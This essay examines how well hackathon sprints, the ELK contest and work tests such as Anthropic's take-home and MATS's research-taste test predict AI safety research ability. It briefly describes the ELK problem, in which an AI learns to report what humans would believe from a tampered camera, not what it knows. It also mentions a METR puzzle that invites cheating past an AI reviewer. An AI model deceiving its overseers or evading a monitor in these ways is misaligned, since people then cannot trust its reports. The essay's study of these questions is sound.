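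Many participants also never finish a report. At the Bogotá site of the June 2026 sprint, 25 people wrote 11 reports, about 2.3 people per report. If that was typical, the 485 reports had about 1,100 authors and nearly one in ten of them became Apart fellows, which makes the programme much less selective than it looks from the 2% figure.

The dates of the fellow and participant counts don't match either. Apart reported the same number of fellows in mid-2025 and in November, while the number of participants rose by about 1,500. More than 1,000 people were taking part in a sprint on the weekend of the November appeal, and they can't have become fellows yet. The mid-2025 figures give 3% and 0.7%.

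By autumn 2026, Apart had added about 3,700 participants and 1,200 projects, or one new project for every three new participants. Before that, it had one project for every ten participants. Coding agents may be helping more people finish, or Apart may have changed how it counts. The number of fellows has apparently changed little, although "100+" could hide some growth. If the fellowship isn't growing with the number of entries, selection depends more on how judges rank the best few, where their scores are least reliable. The *About* page also lists only sprints and fellowships as programmes, so Apart may have dropped the Studio, which allowed a second look at projects with little effort.

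### Who came to Bogotá

At the Bogotá site, 33 people came on the Friday and 25 submitted a report, and most of them had never done AI safety research. Of the 13 who had answered the survey beforehand, nine had at most taken a course or read about the field, including two who had no exposure to it.

The last day of the sprint was also the day of a national election, which the organiser hadn't planned for, so some of the eight participants who didn't submit may have had other commitments. Not submitting doesn't necessarily mean they give up easily.

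Dividing the prizes by region also affected who could call themselves a winner. Colombian teams took all three places for Latin America. Among entries from the 17 sites, three from Africa and two from Asia-Pacific were in the top 10% worldwide, yet Africa had one winner's place and Asia-Pacific had two. This needn't matter for the fellowship if Apart selects people by score. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because Apart was still choosing people for its next stage when the Bogotá organiser wrote about the event.

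The organiser has since directed participants to courses, conferences and entry-level openings. Some of them may well end up in AI safety as a result. The sprint would deserve part of the credit, but the participants' scores would not have contributed.

### Sprints that led to jobs

The best-known case involves METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and what risks they pose. METR needed many tasks to test models on, and in March 2024 it held a sprint with Apart to create them. The 168 participants produced 230 ideas, 108 detailed specifications and 28 working tasks. Ten participants, all of whom had contributed to the working tasks, became Apart fellows. Six months later, six of the ten were moving out of careers in technology and cybersecurity, and the other four were still students.

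Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff, and Apart credits this largely to a hackathon project. Apart's mid-2025 application describes a METR hire, evidently Jawhar, as a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. This background already gave some evidence of his ability, but METR might never have come across him without the hackathon, so Apart's claim is plausible.

This sprint was also unusually close to a work test. Entrants built the kind of thing METR's staff build, so METR could see how well they did part of the job. An employer gets much weaker evidence from a team that spends a weekend on its own question. Apart's account of why METR hired Jawhar appeared in an appeal for donations, so METR's own account would be better evidence, but METR doesn't seem to have published one.

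Apart mentions several other people. Prithvi Shahani used a portfolio of work to get a job at Anthropic. Joseph Miller says the hackathons "substantially accelerated / partly caused" his becoming a full-time interpretability researcher. Philip Quirke went from IT to a project management job at the research organisation FAR AI, and later led research at the company Martian. Quirke's job at FAR AI shows that a "placement" isn't always a research job, so even a complete list of placements would be an imperfect record of who became a good researcher.

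Partners can pay Apart to run a sprint on a topic they choose. Apart says METR used its sprint partly to identify people to hire, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, used one to find students. Other partners mainly want ideas or tests of their tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation commissioned a sprint to gather material for a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting. The sprint drew over 150 sign-ups and 21 entries, two of which contributed to the report.

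A sprint like this has an advantage over an ordinary one for a partner that wants to hire, because the partner can choose a problem it understands, read the entries itself and talk to the entrants whose work it likes. The ranking doesn't need to be accurate as long as the partner reads more than the winning entries.

### What funders have said

Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* reproduces the record of a $161,280 grant for Apart's monthly hackathons from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large foundation. The foundation classified the grant as building the field's capacity and published no assessment of whether the hackathons identify good researchers.

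Individual donors have explained their decisions more fully. In 2023, Apart Research applied on the funding platform Manifund for money to run five more hackathons. Renan Araujo, who had hosted one for about 30 people in Brazil, gave about $5,000. Araujo thought the format made an outsized contribution to talent search, because local groups could use Apart's questions, speakers and judges instead of finding their own. One Brazilian participant used a hackathon project to get into a fellowship. Araujo was less sure about the quality of the research and wanted someone more technical to assess it, but didn't think quality was the main point.

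That makes sense if a sprint is only meant to attract people, but the quality of the research matters if the sprint is also meant to rank them.

Yashvardhan Sharma also contributed but mostly deferred to Araujo, so the second endorsement adds little to the first. Sharma asked Apart to track participants' careers. Esben Kran, who then ran Apart, replied that it hadn't had the capacity to track everyone. In November 2025, Apart still had only limited data on people at its local sites and was trying to improve this.

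A former entrant who had given Apart about $300 wrote *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* (2025) when Apart was close to running out of money. They valued hackathons as a way into the field, but wondered why an organisation with eight staff had no reserves. Apart replied that one fund had rated it highly but turned it down because the fund was short of money. Neither Apart's financial trouble nor its grants are therefore good evidence of whether sprints work.

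A more general doubt is whether the field is short of beginners. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites an estimate that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, while the field lacks senior mentors and experienced managers. If so, simply attracting more beginners is less useful than it was when Araujo gave money in 2023, and choosing well among them matters more, because someone has to decide which of them get the mentors' time.

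### The contest for eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then just Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, ran a contest in early 2022 that was more openly about recruitment. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire.

The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. In ARC's example, an AI controls a vault with a diamond in it. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so everything looks normal. If people reward the AI for answers that look right to them, it may learn to describe what they would believe from watching the camera. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to say whether the diamond was still there.

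*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 for any proposed training method that survived every counterexample ARC had published so far, and up to $50,000 for a promising one that ARC hadn't considered. A proposal could win if ARC needed a new counterexample to refute it, even if it didn't solve the problem.

This was nearly the opposite of a sprint. Entrants had weeks, they all worked on the same problem, and programming skill hardly mattered. Their judges were potential colleagues. ARC also invited naive questions and offered to comment on rough outlines, so it could see how someone reacted when an idea failed. A finished report rarely shows that reaction.

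Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people had submitted 30 proposals by mid-January, and roughly three in ten of those people won something. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible as a board member. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

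ARC doesn't seem to have published how many people it hired through the contest, or how those hires performed. Jacob Hilton won prizes in the first round and later became a researcher at ARC. He was already a researcher at OpenAI when he entered, so ARC could easily have hired him without a contest. But ARC had seen him work on its own problem, which may have helped both sides decide.

Karnofsky mentions that ARC was worried about good candidates ruling themselves out by overestimating how much experience they needed. A contest lets such people try without applying for anything. But Karnofsky expected most entrants to spend more than half their time working out the rules, which may have put off the same people.

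METR has tried a smaller puzzle, on a recruitment page run by the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. The page, *METR*, invites viewers to speed up a program that runs on a GPU, or to cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing. The puzzle is a sensible choice because spotting such cheating is part of METR's work, but METR has apparently not reported hiring anyone through it.

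### Why placements don't show that the scores work

Thirty placements would be good news for Apart even if its judges' scores were useless for choosing fellows. If it had chosen its 105 fellows at random from everyone who finished a report, they would still have had months of mentoring, free computing and help with a paper, and some would have found jobs. Nobody knows whether that number would have been closer to 5 or 25.

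Strong entrants might also have found jobs without Apart's help. The METR hire had started several companies. Thomas-Walters makes a similar point about MATS, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway.

Nobody has tracked what happened to the people Apart turned down. If 1% of the 4,900 or so participants who never became fellows found AI safety jobs, that would be 49 people, more than all of Apart's placements. The rate among fellows would probably still be much higher, but part of the difference would come from the support they got. Without knowing who those 49 were, we couldn't tell whether they had narrowly missed out or scored near the bottom.

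Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including Apart and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking its participants.

In the discussion under the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS mainly tries to speed up careers, so it matters less whether its fellows would eventually have reached the same point without it. Another commenter pointed out that programmes save employers the work of searching for candidates. Both are real benefits, but a programme saves employers work only if the people it picks are better than those it rejects, and checking this again requires knowing what happened to the rejected applicants.

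### A study that would tell

Before the sprint, an organiser would have to publish which outcomes it will measure and ask entrants for permission to follow their progress. Apart Research already collects much of the information it would need. The sign-up form for its *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) has compulsory fields for LinkedIn and Google Scholar profiles, although people can answer "N/A". It also includes optional questions about AI safety experience and whether the person is open to a new job. Anyone analysing the results could use these answers to separate entrants' backgrounds from the work the judges saw.

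The judges would then score every entry, even the weakest, and a second panel would score them all again without seeing names or the first scores. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, shows why one round isn't enough. He judged eight of the 234 entries to Apart's September 2026 sprint, reading seven of them in one long evening, and found with the help of a script that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level as he went. A team could gain that much just by being read late. If each judge on the second panel read the entries in a different random order, this drift would mostly cancel out, and comparing the panels would show how reliable the scores were.

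After about 18 months, the organiser would look up everyone, whether or not they had won. Working full-time in AI safety is the easiest outcome to check, and Thomas-Walters suggests it as the main one, with publications second. But a prize on a CV can itself help someone get a job, and many able people will have gone back to careers they were happy with. So the study would also need to measure research quality, for example by having experts rate people's later work without knowing their sprint results.

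The organiser could pay entrants who have produced no later work to do some. It might choose 100 entrants from across the full range of scores and give each the same 40-hour research task a year after the event. At $50 an hour, this would cost $200,000, less than ARC paid out in prizes. The task would still be short, but each person would do it alone, and the results would cover people whom no programme had selected.

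The results could then separate two effects:

later outcome = a + b × sprint score + t × invited + everything else

Here "invited" is 1 for people who got into the next stage and 0 for everyone else. The number b is how much outcomes improve with the score among people who got the same support, so it measures whether the score predicts outcomes. The number t is the jump in outcomes at the cut-off, which measures the effect of the extra support.

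To estimate t, the organiser would compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, a method called *regression discontinuity*. Judges can barely tell these two groups apart, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the invitation. Thomas-Walters recommends this method for finding out whether programmes help people. The organiser can't use it to find out whether the judges chose well, because an excellent fellowship would help people just above the cut-off even if the scores were worthless. To test the scores, the organiser has to compare people with high, middling and low scores who all got the same treatment.

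The easiest way is to look only at entrants who weren't invited. If Apart invited the top 5%, leaving them out would only reduce a validity of 0.30 to about 0.27, assuming normal distributions. Apart's sprints of June and September 2026 had 450 entries in total. With one outcome per team, such as the average rating of its members, the margin of error on the correlation would be about 0.09, small enough to distinguish a validity of 0.2 from zero. Repeat entrants and missing outcomes would widen it somewhat.

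Measuring the effect of the invitation is much harder. Suppose 20 people fall just above the line and 20 just below, and 40% of the first group and 20% of the second end up working in AI safety. That 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 28 points, so it could easily be luck. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 150 people on each side, more than all the fellows Apart had by November 2025. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programmes.

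A lottery would make better use of small numbers. Apart could invite its five favourite entrants and draw lots among the next 20 for ten more places. Kidd argued against randomising at MATS, because its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows, and a slightly worse cohort might waste their time. That objection is weaker for places where the judges can't reliably tell which entrants are better. Entrants may also mind randomisation less than organisers fear. The organisers of *Man vs. Machine*, a one-day hackathon with METR among its sponsors, planned to assign people at random to work with or without AI, and told them in advance that METR would analyse their submissions and scores.

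Someone who runs a different training programme objected that the three best participants often matter more than the other twelve combined, and that they are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters, replying to a similar point from another commenter, wrote that such people are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. This may be right about the value of a fellowship, but a sprint meant to find exceptional people should be judged on whether it finds them. The organiser could wait three years, pick the ten entrants who have done the best research, and check how they placed in the sprint. If scores were unrelated to later research quality, about one of the ten would have placed in the top tenth. Four or more would be strong evidence that the two are related.

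A little evidence suggests that early impressions can miss such people. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who later did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". However, the senior researcher gave both sets of ratings in retrospect, so faulty memory may have affected them.

Kidd says that the most important results of a fellowship take 6 to 18 months to appear, so a study of the September 2026 sprint couldn't report much before early 2028. Apart could get a first answer sooner from its older sprints. It had 485 reports by November 2025, presumably with judges' scores for most of them, and many of the people who wrote them have public profiles. A blind panel could rescore a sample of the reports, and a few weeks of searching would show where those people are now. Apart would need a legal basis for using the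 data this way, and should publish its plan before looking anyone up, so that it couldn't quietly drop an unwelcome result.

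## Work tests and how well they predict

Nobody has yet run a study like that on a sprint. But personnel psychologists have studied work tests for decades, giving people samples of a job and comparing their scores with how well they did the whole job.

### Why the usual figure fell from 0.54 to 0.33

For a long time, the standard estimate of a work sample's validity was 0.54, the highest figure in a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter that has more than 6,500 citations. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and estimated 0.33.

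The table compares the old and new estimates for some common methods. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same prepared questions and the interviewer scores the answers in a fixed way. Validity also varies between employers, so the last column gives the level it should exceed in about nine out of ten settings, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

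| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Suppose an employer tests two randomly chosen applicants, and scores and performance both follow bell curves. The higher scorer would be the better worker 68% of the time with a validity of 0.54, 61% with 0.33, and 64% with the structured interview's 0.42. Structured interviews do better on average but vary more, so an employer who can't check the results may not lose much by choosing a work sample.

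Sackett and colleagues are best known for finding an error in how earlier reviewers had corrected for range restriction. Some validity studies are *predictive*, meaning the employer tests applicants, hires some of them and rates their work later. Most are *concurrent*, meaning the employer tests people who already work there. Reviewers usually knew how much the range had narrowed only in the predictive studies. They applied a typical correction from those to all the studies, although about 80% were concurrent.

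If a company hires the half of its applicants who score best on a test, scores among the people hired will vary only 60% as much as among all applicants, so the correction factor is 1.67. Another company hires the half who do best in an interview and gives them the test afterwards. If interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, test scores among its staff will vary 92% as much as among all applicants, so the correction factor is 1.09. Using 1.67 for the second company would make the test look far better than it is.

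This is roughly what happened with cognitive tests. The average correlation in the studies behind the old estimate was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable supervisor ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues calculated that such a large range restriction correction could be right only if the employers' original hiring criteria had correlated at 0.80 or more with the test. They dropped that correction, added other data and got 0.31.

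In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) think this goes too far in the other direction. They argue that the original basis for hiring could plausibly correlate at 0.90 with the test, that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer isn't extreme, and that Sackett and colleagues used a method that understates the narrowing. A company that retests its staff with a newer version of the test it hired them on would fit this description. Sackett and colleagues accept that such cases exist but think they are uncommon. The dispute is hard to settle because studies often don't record how the employer chose its staff. Some narrowing probably happens almost everywhere, though, so the new figures are more likely to be slightly low than slightly high.

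The estimate for work samples fell instead because the data improved. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth and colleagues, 2005) found serious problems in the older evidence. An influential 1974 review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples. Some studies had left out the middle third of workers, which exaggerates a correlation (a true 0.30 would come out at about 0.36). In others, the person rating a worker's job performance had also given them the test or knew their score. The average correlation in six studies with this last problem was 0.69.

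Roth and colleagues excluded such results and collected 54 studies. The average observed correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for imperfect measures of performance. Studies published after 1982 had slightly lower observed correlations than earlier ones (0.25 against 0.31). Neither Roth and colleagues nor Sackett and colleagues corrected the figure for range restriction. If scores among staff varied 90% as much as among applicants, 0.33 would become 0.36. Even the factor of 1.5 that Hunter had used for cognitive tests would raise 0.33 only to 0.46, so the old figure of 0.54 looks too high whoever is right about range restriction.

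### Other jobs and research jobs

Roth and colleagues sorted the jobs into five levels of complexity, with receptionists at the bottom, electricians in the middle and scientists at the top. They found no clear trend in validity across the levels. This is mildly reassuring for anyone hiring researchers, but Sackett and colleagues note that simpler jobs make up more of the validation literature because more people hold them. There may be too few studies of complex jobs to show a trend.

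The people who took the tests also differed from fellowship applicants, because in 53 of the 54 studies they already worked in the job. An experienced electrician has had years to learn the tasks in an electrician's test, and gains nothing by cheating in a study. An applicant to a research fellowship may never have done research, badly wants the place and could use an AI model to cheat. Sackett and colleagues say, in line with OPM's advice, that work samples generally don't suit entry-level hiring where people will learn the skills on the job, as they do in many fellowships.

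Performance is also harder to judge in research. A supervisor can see within days whether an electrician's wiring works, but often has to wait months to learn whether a research idea was any good. A work test for electricians can include most of the tasks they do in a week, but a research test lasting a few hours can't include the parts of research that take longer.

A work test doesn't have to be used alone. Sackett and colleagues looked at every combination of five common selection methods and found that the average validity of the combinations fell only from 0.51 to 0.47 under their revised figures. None of those combinations included a work sample, however, and Roth and colleagues found that adding one to a cognitive test raised validity by only 0.06.

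A reasonable guess is that a carefully made work test for a research job would have an observed correlation of about 0.2 with a mentor's rating. A test that covers the wrong part of the job could easily do worse.

### Anthropic's take-home

In November 2023, Anthropic was short of performance engineers, who make the programs that train and run AI models use their chips efficiently. Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, asked on Twitter for people to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the company could interview. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes the take-home test that Anthropic used to choose among them and how AI models twice made it useless.

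Hume spent two weeks designing the take-home test. The task had to resemble the job and give candidates many chances to show their skill, so that a score wouldn't depend on one insight. It also had to be deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. Hume wanted it to be enjoyable and not to require specialised knowledge, which good engineers could learn later. Candidates worked in their own editor for four hours with nobody watching. They could use AI, although Anthropic normally asks candidates not to in take-homes.

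The test used a simulator of a made-up AI chip. The chip can carry out several operations in one clock cycle, apply one instruction to many numbers and split work between several cores, but only if the programmer arranges it. Candidates received a program that worked through a tree of data one step at a time, and had to make it finish in fewer cycles. The original version also had a bug that they needed to fix first. The score was the cycle count, so differences between judges couldn't affect it.

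One person from the Twitter group scored far above everyone else and joined in early February 2024. The new hire immediately began speeding up core routines and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Hume writes that the test "proved predictive". It did in this case, but one excellent hire is weak evidence about a test, and a test's designer will naturally notice when the top scorer they just hired does well.

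About 1,000 people completed the take-home over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers, who made up most of its performance engineering team. It also helped identify strong candidates with little experience, which is the aim of programmes that look for unknown people. Several of the team's best performers came directly from undergraduate study, and their take-home results gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them.

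But Hume doesn't report how scores correlated with later performance. Everyone hired this way had done well on the test, and Anthropic can't know how the people it turned down would have performed. The later interviews or the number of strong applicants could also explain much of why the team had good engineers.

### How Claude beat the test

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every human solution from the four-hour test.

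This was easy to fix because the problem was deeper than anyone could explore in four hours. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version there. This version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, because four-hour blocks were hard to schedule and were delaying applications by weeks.

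The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour. It then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed allowed no further improvement. When Hume told the model how low the cycle count could go, it found the trick that gets around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best score achieved in that time by a human, a candidate who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

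Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But candidates typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be so far ahead that their best strategy might have been to leave the work to it.

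Hume next tried a harder problem from real work at Anthropic, which was to rearrange data on a chip without causing delays in memory access. Opus 4.5 found a solution that Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule that solution out, and the model solved the new version too when it had more time to think. Engineers have struggled with such problems on many kinds of chip, so the model had probably seen plenty of similar examples in training.

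The third version no longer resembles the job. Candidates solve puzzles in the style of the Zachtronics programming games, with a tiny set of odd instructions and the goal of using as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it. The test provides no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether to build some, perhaps by asking an AI model to write them. Hume considers that decision part of what the test measures.

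Using several separate puzzles should make the score more reliable, as Hume suspects. By the formula for averaging judges, if a single puzzle had a reliability of 0.3, six together would have a reliability of 0.72. Hume also reports that scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that a very capable colleague scored higher than any candidate so far. Hume gives no figures, and a correlation with past work doesn't show that the scores predict later performance at Anthropic.

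Hume regrets losing realism but writes that it "may be a luxury we no longer have". Going by the psychologists' figures, losing it might not make the test much less predictive. A test made of unfamiliar puzzles is closer to a cognitive ability test than to a work sample, and the revised average is 0.31 for cognitive ability tests and 0.33 for work samples. But the reason to trust a work sample is that anyone can see how it relates to the job, so an employer who replaces it with puzzles needs to check that high scorers do better work.

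Anthropic effectively turned the old take-home into a contest by releasing the original task to the public with no time limit. It invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result at its launch, to send in their code and a CV. In January 2026, the fastest human solution was still well ahead of Claude's best. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, and Hume hasn't published an update on whether the puzzles still work as a test.

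### Hiring at Anthropic since then

Another Anthropic hiring manager, Rieseberg (2026), reports in *Hunger beats tenure* dropping the traditional coding interview in October 2026. The interview used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on Rieseberg's teams, but Claude is now better at the tasks, and the most effective people on the teams succeed regardless of how good they are at them.

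A test that an AI model can pass can still be informative, because an employer can watch candidates work without AI. It loses its value if candidates can secretly use the model or if the job no longer requires the skill. Rieseberg mainly argues the latter, but the evidence comes from people Anthropic had already hired, many of whom had presumably passed a coding interview. As with Google's contest winners, a skill can look irrelevant among colleagues because the employer hired nobody without it.

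Others, like Rieseberg, are looking for something else. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. AI safety employers told MATS Research much the same. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary of the same research, junior positions fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hiring in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and performance engineering was especially affected. So Anthropic may now have less use for the take-home's greatest success, finding excellent people straight out of university.

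This makes a good work test harder to design. According to Hume, performance engineers still do difficult debugging, design systems, check that they are correct, and simplify Claude's code. Hume thinks this work is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

### The MATS test of research taste

MATS tried to test judgment directly in 2026 by having applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. The results of this test and the CodeSignal findings come from the same unsigned analyses from May 2026, hosted outside MATS's domain. Some of the written conclusions in these analyses don't match their numbers, so it's safer to rely on the numbers.

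MATS compared applicants' grades with whether at least one research stream later ranked them.

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

Across all 393 people, the score predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.634 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694), where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 24 flagged applicants lower the AUC a little because they had high scores but streams rarely ranked them.

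Ranked applicants averaged 54.2 points and unranked applicants 50.4, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. The middle half of the ranked group scored between 49.9 and 60.1, and the middle half of the unranked group between 44.7 and 55.2, so the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

MATS would have lost 74 of the 100 unflagged applicants whom streams ranked if it had considered only people with the top grade, and 6 if it had removed only those with the lowest grade. The test therefore looks more useful for screening out weak applicants than for identifying the best, if mentors' choices were sound.

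A ranking is a mentor's decision about whom to take, made before the applicant has done any research in the programme. Some mentors may have used the test grades to make that decision. MATS attributes the low share of flagged applicants to streams looking past their high scores, which suggests that streams could see the results. If mentors did use the grades, the test would predict rankings to some extent even if it were unrelated to research ability.

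The test was also optional for each stream. Streams ranked 26% of the applicants who took it and 11% of those who didn't. The difference can't be attributed to the test, because the applicants who took it already had higher composite scores from their applications (2.68 on average, against 2.25).

The most promising result is that taste scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03). Among the people who took the test, the composite predicted who was ranked with an AUC of 0.624, about the same as the test. Because the two scores are nearly unrelated and each predicts a little, they should predict better together. If both follow bell curves, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.68. That would be a useful gain for a short exercise, although MATS concludes that the test adds nothing dramatic. The gain would again be only in predicting mentors' choices.

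MATS could probably get most of the work test's predictive value from half the test. The two parts correlate at 0.64, and the first part alone has the same AUC as the total score. The analysis suggests cutting the test to one part, which would save applicants time.

A writing test for policy applicants did worse. Streams ranked 16 of the 82 people who took it, and the ranked and unranked groups both had an average score of 3.2 and a median of 3.5. MATS nevertheless concludes that ranked applicants scored visibly higher. These figures don't show that the test has any value, though it could still have some, since only 16 people were ranked.

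### A five-hour engineering test

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a MATS stream called Megastream, which sets its own five-hour research-engineering take-home test. MATS used this test as an outside check on the composite score from applications. The correlation between the two scores was 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the test, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26.

Range restriction probably lowered the correlation, because people reached the test partly on the basis of their composite scores. The two scores also have different purposes. Half of the composite is research skills and 15% is soft skills, and there's no strong reason to expect either to help someone finish an engineering task in five hours.

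MATS calls this its cleanest check of the composite against an outside measure. But the take-home is also a selection test, and nobody has published how well it predicts anything. The lack of correlation between the two could mean that one of them is a poor measure, or that they are useful for different things. Only the fellows' later work could show which explanation is right.

Megastream clearly gave weight to its take-home test. The six people who received offers averaged 31.8 points, and the 80 it rejected after the test averaged 22.2. Yet mentors elsewhere evidently wanted many of those 80, since 29% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 19% of all applicants at that stage. Some streams need different skills, so failing one organisation's work test is weak evidence about an applicant's prospects in research.

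### What applications explain

Mentors' ratings after admission are a better criterion than rankings because they reflect some actual research. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the source of the figures given earlier, found that applications explained 8% of the variation in those ratings in a cohort of 57 fellows, 34% in one of 67 and 26% in one of 55. It summarises this as less than 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for the last two.

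Fitting several features to so few people makes these percentages too high. The first cohort had about five features, such as education and the CodeSignal score. The other two had about nine, after MATS added reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publications. Features with no predictive value would still explain about 9%, 14% and 17% on average in the three cohorts. The usual statistical adjustment reduces the results to about zero, 23% and 12%.

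In the two later cohorts, this corresponds to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34 between the best formula and the ratings. Both are higher than the 0.26 found for work samples in other jobs, even though the formula used only readings of the applications and no work test. The comparison isn't fair, since the formula was chosen to fit these fellows and might do worse on the next cohort. On the other hand, the fellows had all been selected, which tends to lower the correlations. Still, a work test is only worth an applicant's time if it adds something to a careful reading of the application.

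No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, although reviewers' scores for research independence seemed predictive in both cohorts that had them. According to the analysis, MATS can at best hope to identify the people likely to do badly, and ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork. The data cover too few fellows to prove this, but the research-taste grades show a similar pattern.

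### Measured evidence and borrowed evidence

Almost all the measured evidence on work tests comes from jobs other than research. No one has published a correlation between a work test for AI safety research and how well people later did that research. The CodeSignal scores are the closest substitute, and they didn't predict mentors' ratings of the people admitted. Nanda's 12-hour research task is much more like the job, but no one has published figures for it. Anthropic's take-home has the best record of any test at an AI company, but that record is one manager's account of hiring engineers.

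Programmes have found that applicants with better grades on the research-taste test were more likely to be chosen. The belief that those applicants will also do better research rests on the 54 older studies and on the sensible idea that a test should resemble the job. This is a decent reason to use a work test, particularly as the usual alternatives aren't well supported for research either, but it doesn't justify trusting small differences in the scores.

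MATS could improve on this fairly soon. Its May 2026 analyses had no mentor ratings for the summer cohort because the programme had only just begun, but mentors will have worked with those fellows for months by now. If 60 of the fellows took the research-taste test, the margin of error on the correlation between their scores and their mentors' ratings would be about 0.25. That is nearly as large as the average correlation in Roth and colleagues' studies, so MATS could hardly tell a typical work test from a useless one with a single cohort. Four cohorts of that size would halve the margin.

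A quicker way is to test people who have already done the job, as the psychologists did. MATS has mentor ratings for about 200 fellows from the three cohorts before summer 2026. If all of them took the research-taste test now, MATS would have an answer within weeks, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Some would refuse, and the fellows have had more practice at research since their mentors rated them. But none of them got into MATS because of the test, so range restriction would be a much smaller problem than it was for the coding scores.

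## Choosing a sprint, a work test or both

An organiser choosing between a sprint and a work test has no measurements of how well either predicts performance in AI safety research, so they have to rely on rough estimates and on practical differences, which are easier to see.

| | Research sprint | Work test |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Almost anyone who is free that weekend | Usually people who have passed an earlier screen |
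| Hours asked of candidates | About 20, on fixed days | Usually 2 to 5, on a day the candidate picks |
| Staff time | Weeks of organising, then about an hour of judging per report | Days or weeks of designing the task, then anything from seconds to an hour per candidate |
| Individual credit | Shared by the team | Clear, if the candidate did the work |
| Common conditions | Same deadline, but different problems, teammates and mentors | Same task and time limit |
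| Resistance to AI help | Low | Low at home, high if someone watches |
| What the rejected gain | A report to show people, contacts and practice | Usually little, sometimes feedback |

Applying through a work test often takes candidates longer than the table suggests, because the test is rarely the whole application. For winter 2027, MATS asked for two answers of 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants to its empirical track who advanced then took a coding assessment of three to five hours, and mentors could add their own interviews and tests. One person accepted for autumn 2026 spent 35 to 40 hours applying, more than half of them writing answers for nine research streams. But MATS asks for most of those hours only from applicants it hasn't already rejected, whereas everyone in a sprint spends the weekend working before learning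 anything about their chances.

The two methods take similar amounts of staff time if equal numbers of people enter. If 1,000 sprint entrants write one report for every 2.3 people, as they did in Bogotá, there are about 435 reports. If three judges each spend 20 minutes on every report, judging takes 435 hours in total. Marking 1,000 work tests at half an hour each takes 500 hours. Work tests save staff time mainly because programmes give them to fewer people. A computer can also score some of them, but Hume's experience at Anthropic shows that it takes real work to design such a test and to replace it whenever AI models catch up.

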